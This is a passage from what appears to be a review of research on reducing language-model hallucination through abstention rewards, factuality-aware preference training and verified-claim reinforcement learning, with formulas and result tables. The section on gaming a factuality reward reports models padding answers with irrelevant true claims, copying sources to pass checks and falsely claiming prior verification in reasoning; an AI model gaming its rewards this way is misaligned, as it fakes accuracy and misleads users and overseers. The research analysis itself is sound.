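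Such a check can help users and still lower a model's leaderboard score. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Two attempts will agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time. With a penalty of 3, the check raises the expected score from −0.6 to −0.12, which is still worse than abstaining. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over four alternatives, the attempts agree on a wrong one only 4% of the time, and the score rises to +0.24. In both cases, accuracy drops from 60% to 36%. The check can remove right answers but never add any, so it can't raise a model's score on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

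### From benchmark scores to training rewards

Early attempts to train abstention used examples rather than penalties. The best known is R-Tuning, from 2024. Wei and colleagues' relabelling method, which uses their 256-sample test, is a version of it. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on CRAG questions, its wrong answers without documents fell by 5 percentage points, to 39.5% of all questions, but its correct answers fell by 14 points, to 25.8%. Most of the new abstentions therefore replaced correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no term that penalises unnecessary abstentions, and its labels describe the model as it was before training.

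Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

The binary reward cannot teach a model to prefer an abstention to an error, because it gives both −1. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions and the wrong answers both become less likely. In the earlier birthday example, with one correct date, one abstention and two wrong dates, the binary rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The correct date gets an advantage of 1.73, and the abstention gets −0.58, the same as each wrong date, whereas it got +0.30 under the ternary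 reward.

Making the penalty harsher in a binary reward changes nothing under GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Rewards of 1 and −100 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1. Only a separate reward for abstention makes a difference, and its effect depends only on its relative position between the other two. Raising the penalty for wrong answers is therefore equivalent to raising the reward for abstaining. For example, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer have the same effect as 1, 0.5 and −1. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention a and a wrong answer −L, the threshold for answering is (a + L)/(1 + L).

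During training, the binary reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. This is the most direct support for Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives, because the two runs differed only in how they scored an abstention. With the ternary reward, abstention became more common in groups where every attempt was wrong and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. (Wei and colleagues describe the latter groups as penalising abstention, which is a little loose. The birthday group has a correct answer and still rewards it.)

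The table below shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored on CRAG when given up to 50 web pages per question. All figures except those in the last column are shares of all questions.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 47% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% | 41% |
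| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 40% |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 26% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by 24 points and raised accuracy by 8. The abstention reward accounts for only part of this. In the binary run, which had no such reward, reinforcement learning on CRAG still improved accuracy, probably because the model got better at using the documents, and cut wrong answers by 4 points. The other 20 points came with the ternary reward, which left accuracy 3.7 points lower than in the binary run. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

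Wei and colleagues graded these answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When they regraded them with two models from other developers, TruthRL's rate of wrong answers was 20.2% and 18.2%, so the result does not depend on a single judge. Training does require a capable verifier, however. With a simple rule-based one, the model ended up abstaining on almost everything.

Most of the abstentions were appropriate. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, TruthRL abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%, whereas models trained with supervised learning or a binary reward were wrong on nearly all of them. Labelling the knowledge boundary in advance did not improve the results. When Wei and colleagues gave an abstention the full reward of 1 on questions that had failed the 256-sample test, wrong answers rose slightly, to 21.9%. They suspect that the labels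 go out of date as the model changes. GRPO avoids this problem because it uses the current model's answers to each question.

Larger models also benefited, though they had less room to improve. On the same test, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### How much should an abstention earn?

The reward for abstaining need not be zero, though zero is a natural choice. Wei and colleagues tried two alternatives on CRAG with documents. The thresholds in the table below follow from the formula above, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The last two columns give each model's score under two assumptions about how much an error should count against it.

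| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they score models by correct answers minus wrong ones, the same trade-off that a reward of zero trains for. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much as a correct answer adds, the model trained with a positive reward for abstaining scores higher.

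The models also respond roughly as the theory predicts. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced correct answers by only 1.1 points, so about one in eight of the answers given up was right. Raising it to 0.5 increased abstentions by another 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by another 6.1 points, so nearly two in three of those given up were right. A model that followed its thresholds exactly would give up answers with a 25–50% chance of being right in the first step and 50–75% in the second. The match is only approximate because these are differences between separately trained models.

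In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward on smaller models and found much rougher behaviour. They used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I Don't Know" to each question as a fifth option. The cells give correct, wrong and abstained responses as percentages of all questions.

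| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining never scores better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward rose by a quarter of a point. A plausible explanation is that Granite is poor at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. Its overall accuracy is just under 50%, so if its confidence is close to that on every question, it should answer nearly all of them at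 a threshold of 37.5% and almost none at 50%.

Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severely reducing accuracy. Their Granite results contradict this, and their Qwen results only partly support it. At a reward of 0, Qwen was 10 points less accurate than the untrained model and made as many errors. At 0.3, its correct and wrong answers both fell by 17 points, which is a net gain if a wrong answer subtracts three times what a correct answer adds, but not if it subtracts the same amount. The test set had only around 100 questions, so figures near 50% could be off by 10 points either way.

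Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the open-ended mathematics questions in the MATH benchmark, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model was right on 35% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%, which they describe as halving the untrained model's errors. The model that never learned to abstain was right on 66% and wrong on 34%, so it scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly four times the reward for a right one. When a model can learn to solve the questions, training it to abstain may be less useful than training it to answer them.

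### Is some hallucination inevitable?

Several theorists have argued that no training can eliminate hallucination. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala themselves published a proof in 2024, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues also review other results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. There are also questions that no computer can answer in a reasonable time, such as what a securely encrypted message contains.

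Kalai and colleagues accept the proofs but not the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. The 2024 proof does not apply to this system because it is not calibrated in the sense of δ, and the other results do not apply because it gives up breadth. "I don't know" is also a valid reply to a request to decrypt a message. In OpenAI's post on the paper, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those questions rather than get them wrong.

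This reply is correct, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The database system can check whether it holds an answer, whereas a language model has to estimate its chance of being right. Even with perfect estimates, a model that answers whenever it is more than 90% sure could still get up to 10% of its attempts wrong. To avoid all errors, it would have to answer only when certain, and a general-purpose assistant might then hardly answer at all. A penalty lets developers choose how many errors to accept in return for more answers, but TruthRL still gets a quarter of its attempts wrong.

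Wrong answers still need a larger penalty than abstentions when the model has a search engine, because a scoring rule that ignores abstentions rewards guessing whenever the search fails. On CRAG, giving the untrained Llama model web pages raised its correct answers from 40.1% to 48.8% but lowered its wrong answers only from 44.5% to 43.5%, so most of the gain came from a drop in abstentions.

### Would users accept it?

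Developers may have a commercial reason to hesitate, because users might prefer an assistant that always sounds sure to one that often declines to answer. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL's Llama model abstained on 45% of the CRAG questions, up from 15%. Wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while correct answers fell by only 1.4 points. But users notice every "I don't know", and they often cannot tell when a confident answer is false. Benchmarks like CRAG do not measure which model people would keep using.

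One reply is that the threshold can differ between uses. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the task and the user and is impractical to work out case by case. If a model learns to follow a threshold stated in its instructions, the company deploying it can require 90% confidence in a medical product and ask for a best guess in a pub quiz. The researchers also acknowledge that just saying "I don't know" is often not the most useful way to express doubt. A model can instead leave out a detail it is unsure of, ask a question or hedge. Someone who asks for Kalai's birthday, for example, might find it useful to know that it is in autumn.

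## The case for preference training on truer answers

The rewards in the last section treat each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. Long answers rarely fit one of those labels, but a person or a program can still judge which of two is better. Developers use preference training on such judgements to make assistants more helpful, and its advocates argue that it can also reduce hallucination if the answers are ranked by how true they are. Ranking them by overall quality, the usual practice, often makes hallucination worse.

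### What ordinary preferences teach

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training for instruction following affected a model's factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. Then they had the model score its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and used DPO to train it on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. Its answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests, became 64% longer. Its biographies went from an average of 21.1 correct and 26.8 false facts to 24.6 correct and 35.0 false, so about 70% of the added facts were false.

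Other early evidence was mixed. Meta's chat version of Llama-2 70B made 43.6 false claims per biography in the same test. But in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the chat version of Llama-2 7B got 74.8% of its biographical facts right, compared with 70.1% for a model fine-tuned only on sample biographies.

Training on human preferences made summaries less faithful. Ye and colleagues compared three models before and after reinforcement learning on people's overall judgements of Reddit summaries. AlignScore, a measure of how consistent a summary is with its source, fell by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama-3.2. FactCC, another consistency metric, fell for BART and Llama-3.2 but rose for GPT-J.

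The most direct recent test is by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They trained seven open models with ordinary DPO, and the hallucination rate rose in five. They defined this rate as the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. They attribute the increase to annotators who prefer fluent, confident answers, and give the hypothetical example of one choosing "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" over plain "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. They did not measure how much confidence sways annotators, but they did show that some of the labels were harmful. When they swapped the labels on every pair whose preferred answer was the less factual one, and changed nothing else, hallucination fell in all five models they compared, including from 8.0% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

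### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective given earlier, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty. The best possible model under that objective satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

DPO also assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels, and nobody has to train a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

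−log σ( β · m ),  with  m = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, each making ten claims. Biography A has two false claims and biography B has five, including the claim that he plays the flute. A is therefore y_w and B is y_l. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A 7.4 times more likely and B 20 times less likely, m is 2 + 3 = 5. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

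m depends only on the difference between the two changes. If A became 2.7 times less likely and B 403 times less likely, m would still be 5. DPO can therefore make both biographies less likely, and the pair doesn't determine which texts become more likely instead. The label also doesn't record how much truer A is. Raising A's probability reinforces its two false claims along with its eight true ones.

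### Where the pairs come from

Tian and colleagues built their preference pairs without human labels. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people and compared every possible pair about the same person, which gives up to 13,320 pairs. They did the same with answers to medical questions. In one version, the preferred answer was the one with the higher FActScore, computed against Wikipedia.

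The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This method relies on models answering more consistently when they know the answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with facts counted per response.

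| Training | Biographies: correct | False | Precision | Medical: correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on the Wikipedia pairs led to answers with more correct facts and fewer false ones, whereas training on the confidence pairs mainly reduced the false ones. Because FActScore supplied both the Wikipedia labels and the final scores, Tian and colleagues also had people check answers from the older Llama-1-7B. By their count, factual precision rose 26 points for biographies, close to the 25 measured with FActScore, but 18 points for medical answers, compared with 27 by FActScore.

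A model can also judge its own claims directly. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether each claim in an answer was true, then ranked answers by the average probability it gave to "true". Their premise was that judging an answer is easier than producing one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama-2-7B picked the right option 54% of the time when asked the question and 65% when it judged each option as true or false. The model was overconfident as a judge, so they trained it on its own answers to about 82,000 questions, marked against known answers. This raised the figure to 70%.

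DPO on the resulting pairs raised Llama-2-7B's FActScore on biographies from 40.5% to 46.5%. But the number of false claims also rose, from an average of 12.7 per biography to 14.4. The score still rose because correct claims increased more, from 8.8 to 12.1.

Self-evaluation also works poorly on subjects about which a model has learned little. On medical exam questions, even the trained judge scored the right answer above a random wrong one only 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. And if a model assigns high probability to a false claim, answers that contain the claim will score higher on both confidence and self-evaluation.

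### Why truer examples can backfire

Training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which raised the factual precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on these better biographies and tested it without documents. Its precision was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on its own unaided biographies. With DPO, precision fell to 23.5% when the document-assisted biographies were the preferred answers and the unaided ones were the rejected answers. It rose to 41.6% when both answers were unaided and ranked by FActScore.

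Lin and colleagues argue that the assisted biographies contain facts the model never learned, so training on them teaches it to assert things it does not know. The pairs themselves may be a second cause. Every preferred answer came from one set-up and every rejected answer from another, so the model could learn to write as if it had documents to consult when it has none. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found a similar drop with the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of sentences free of hallucination fell from 49.2% to 39.4%, and they suspect that the mismatch between the prompts caused it.

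### FLAME: truth and helpfulness together

FLAME applies the lesson of the pilot study to general instructions. Some of these call for facts, such as a request for a history of coffee, and others do not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. A language model first sorts the instructions into these two kinds, and the method then changes both stages of training for the 70-billion-parameter model.

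In supervised fine-tuning, the method keeps the human answers to instructions that don't call for facts. For instructions that do, it replaces each human answer with ten answers from the pretrained model, which is shown five similar instructions with human answers as examples. The model therefore learns the style of a good answer from people but takes its facts from what it learned in pretraining.

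In the DPO stage, FLAME keeps the usual instruction-following pairs and adds 3,315 factuality pairs. For each fact-based instruction, a verifier with access to documents scores four sampled answers by their share of correct facts, and the best and worst form a pair. In the results below, the win rate is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to that of the model trained with ordinary DPO. The other columns show results on biographies.

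| Training of Llama-2 70B | Win rate | Correct facts | False facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| … plus instruction pairs (ordinary DPO) | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| … plus factuality pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| … plus both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| FLAME, first stage only | 29.1% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
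| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Optimising for helpfulness or factuality alone gave worse results on the other. The instruction pairs reward detail, including detail that the model gets wrong. The factuality pairs reward leaving out doubtful claims, which can make an answer less useful. Training on the factuality pairs alone still raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%, so it reduced helpfulness only in comparison with ordinary DPO.

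The full FLAME method matched ordinary DPO on helpfulness while producing 19% fewer false claims per biography and slightly more correct ones. It also did better on two other sets of factual requests. But much of the original problem remains. FLAME's second stage added nine false claims per biography along with six correct ones, and the finished model still made slightly more false claims than the one trained only on human answers.

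Lin and colleagues also tested training without sorting the instructions. Starting from the model trained on human answers, they drew factuality pairs from every instruction. Precision rose from about 45% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Learning from single sentences

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, DPO makes the false claims in A likelier and the true claims in B less likely. Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out of the loss. Write g(s) for the log of how much likelier a sentence s has become than under the reference model, given the prompt and the sentences before it. Then

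M_w = sum of g(s) over the correct sentences of y_w

M_l = sum of g(s) over the false sentences of y_l

loss = −log σ( β · (M_w − M_l) )

If each claim were its own sentence, the model would learn from A's eight true claims and B's five false ones, and the remaining seven claims would have no direct effect.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. For each question, they sampled answers from the model, used the ANAH-v2 verifier to check every sentence, and paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. The 177 test questions share no topics with the training set.

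| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sentences without hallucination (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO on the same data | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Mask-DPO scores best under both verifiers, which supports the idea behind it, but the size of the improvement depends on the verifier. False sentences fell by two thirds under ANAH-v2, which also labelled the training pairs. Under FActScore, false facts per answer fell by only 13%, from 21.3 to 18.6.

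### Correcting the labels and adding a margin

Mask-DPO needs a mark for every sentence. F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, uses one label per answer, with h = 0 for a factual answer and h = 1 for a hallucinated one. It first swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. After that, the difference Δh = h_l − h_w is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The loss is

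−log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

where m is the same as in ordinary DPO and λ is a margin, set to 100 in the main experiments. If both answers are factual, or both hallucinated, this is ordinary DPO and the original preference stands.

The margin keeps a factuality pair influential for longer. In ordinary DPO, a pair's pull on the model is proportional to σ(−β · m), so it fades as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, for example, an ordinary pair pulls at only 0.7% of full strength by the time m reaches 50, while a factuality pair with λ = 100 still pulls at 99%. A large margin therefore tends to move the model a long way from the reference model.

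The training data were 45,000 pairs of answers, drawn from Skywork, an existing preference dataset, and from answers into which a language model had inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers for factuality. In 20,000 pairs only the rejected answer was hallucinated, in 15,000 both were factual, and in 10,000 both were hallucinated. For held-out prompts, the table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 for factuality.

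| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, although Gemma-2-2B was still worse after training than before. The margin generally helped more than the label swaps. On Qwen3-8B, the swaps alone cut the hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone cut it to 15.0%, and the two together cut it to 8.4%.

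These figures probably overstate the drop in false claims. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, though its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8). It also seems to have graded more than factuality. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a request for help breaking into an agency's encrypted messages. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and got 1 out of 10 for factuality because the grader judged this illegal and unethical, while the F-DPO model refused and got 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse harmful requests.

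### Summaries from imperfect metrics

No single automatic metric reliably measures summary quality, so Ye and colleagues combine two that take little compute, the similarity metric SBERTScore and the entailment metric SummaC. They keep a pair of summaries only if both metrics score the same one higher, which removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs. They then train with DPO on the remaining pairs. The method needs no human labels or reference summaries.

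The two summaries in a pair are also nearly identical. In one version, they are the two most probable outputs of beam search, which may differ by only a few words. The model then has little to learn from except the difference in content.

The method helped the older models most. On news articles, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, from 59.7 to 75.8 for GPT-J and from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, which brought BART close to much newer models. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.7 points. Ye and colleagues suspect the gain was small because the metrics scored only the final summary and did not count mistakes in the reasoning before it.

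### Old pairs

Most of these studies collected their pairs once, before DPO began. Training changes the model, which may then start to make mistakes that no pair covers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of general preference training in which DPO on fixed data did worse than methods that keep sampling new answers. The usual remedy is to sample and label new pairs from the updated model, then train again.

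None of the factuality studies above tested how much fresh pairs would help, but Gu and colleagues ran a related experiment. Mask-DPO reached 77.5% on their main measure when the pairs contained the model's own answers, but 59.4% when the answers came from a different model, InternLM2-7B. Pairs evidently work better when they contain the model's own mistakes, so they should become less useful as those mistakes change. They could still help, since F-DPO improved most of its models with ready-made pairs that those models had not written.

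### Short answers

Preference pairs ranked by factual precision may teach a model to be brief instead of truthful, because a model can raise its precision by saying less. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that models learn in preference training generally.

Preference training on truer answers has varied effects on how much a model writes. Tian and colleagues' confidence pairs cut the average number of facts in a Llama-2 biography from 17.4 to 13.4, but their Wikipedia pairs raised it to 19.1. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, factuality pairs alone shortened biographies by about 5% and lengthened answers to the other three sets of requests, so brevity cannot explain the whole gain in precision.

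FLAME limits the problem by discarding factuality pairs whose answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and by also training on instruction pairs. Ye and colleagues use pairs of near-identical summaries, which leave less room for a difference in length, but their trained models still learned to drop details. When ChatGPT judged overall quality, it preferred the trained models' summaries to those from the models before this training in only 39% to 51% of comparisons, often because the other summary had more detail.

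### Wrong labels

DPO learns from wrong labels just as it does from right ones. According to Xiao and colleagues, it is more sensitive to them than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which can smooth over some of the errors. An earlier method for summaries assumed that beam-search output is always more faithful than output from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, but this is only true on average. When Ye and colleagues trained BART on news articles under this assumption, its AlignScore fell from 61.9 to 36.3. When they used the two metrics to label the same type of pair, the score rose to 86.1.

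The filter for agreement between metrics is an unreliable remedy. Ye and colleagues report that it raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five. More careful labelling can also fail. Lin and colleagues tried to skip sentences that needed no fact-check, such as "Of course", but the classifier that identified them made mistakes, and precision on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%.

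A simple labelling method can work better than a more sophisticated one. Tian and colleagues compared word matching with GPT-3.5 for deciding whether two sampled answers matched. Word matching missed many paraphrases, but training on its labels led to 84.0% precision on biographies, against 79.4% with GPT-3.5. They suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, whereas GPT-3.5 errs in both. An error that lowers the scores of both answers equally leaves their order unchanged. Two metrics that share a weakness will agree on a wrong label, and the filter will keep it.

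## The case for rewarding verified content during reinforcement learning

Preference pairs go out of date as training changes the model, so advocates of online reinforcement learning have a verifier check new answers throughout training. The verifier is the hard part, because a computer cannot check the facts in a long biography as reliably as it can check a sum or test a piece of code.

### Fresh answers compared with old pairs

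Two research groups have compared online training with DPO using the same measure of truth for both. Chen, Asai and colleagues ranked answers from Qwen3-8B with VeriScore and trained the model on the ranked pairs with DPO. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%. When they used VeriScore as the reward in GRPO instead, the share fell to 40.6%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, found a much smaller difference with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised factual precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, and replacing DPO with GRPO and a reward for precision alone raised it to 69.7%. The methods differed more in overall quality. GPT-4o preferred the GRPO model's answers to the original model's in 43.5% of comparisons, and the DPO model's in 37.8%. Both figures are below 50%, so by this measure both methods made the answers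 worse overall, even though they were more accurate.

### A reward built from checked claims

The Meta recipe, first released in August 2025, aims to fix that loss of quality. Its training data are 7,000 questions that Llama 4 wrote in the style of real requests to chatbots, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of them, the original model writes ten answers, each with a section of reasoning first, and supervised fine-tuning on the most precise one teaches it the format. The other questions are for online training, which repeats these steps:

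1. The model writes four answers to a question.
2. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracts the verifiable claims from each answer and judges them against Google search results.
3. The original model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether the new answer is better.
4. A formula turns these judgements into a reward, which GRPO uses to update the model.

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise the reward is

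r = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that the search results support, and J is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 if not. The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

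The table shows Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' results with these terms switched on and off. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts, with claims counted per answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
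| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

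The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. It hallucinated 31.9% of its claims, down from 55.0%, and made 23% more supported claims. Most of the extra detail came from a few sets of prompts. On LongFact, a set of broad factual questions, the number of supported claims barely changed (36.8 to 37.2), while precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4%.

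One of the paper's examples is a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left these out, but in its reasoning it accepted the hospital's address on the grounds that it had "verified it before", although it had no search engine. The reward covers only the final answer, so it does not penalize false statements in the reasoning. *FARCA* (2026) describes a reward that also covers the reasoning. It checks the facts there against evidence and weights each score by its reliability.

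### How models game a factuality reward

Rewarding truthfulness alone can make a model say much less. A reward based on the average truthfulness of an answer's claims cut recall on one benchmark by almost half in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Rewarding precision alone did not have this effect in the Meta experiment, where the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator probably helped, because it gives an answer with one true claim a score of only 0.5 and an answer with ten true claims a score of 0.91. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term rewards longer answers whenever precision stays the same.

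The term also determines which doubtful claims are worth including. Adding a claim raises the expected value of F/(T + 1) only if its chance of being true exceeds the current value. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, the next one should be at least 73% likely to be true. This threshold rises as the rest of the answer gets more accurate. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a fixed threshold instead. Each claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a constant ε, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds ε. This applies the logic of a penalty for wrong answers to each claim separately.

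Neither formula distinguishes relevant truths from irrelevant ones. The earlier answer about Leon Wildes and immigration law is one example. Amatya and colleagues trained their own model with the Meta reward and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. They compared five training methods, and when they removed irrelevant claims from the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

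A model that answers from supplied documents can game the reward by copying, because a sentence taken word for word from a source will pass a check against that source even if the answer is hard to read or of little use. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that the common defences only shift the problem. Repetition can also distort a reward that counts claims, so *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, groups claims with the same meaning and scores one from each group.

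### One contradiction and the reward is zero

In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a simpler reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise.

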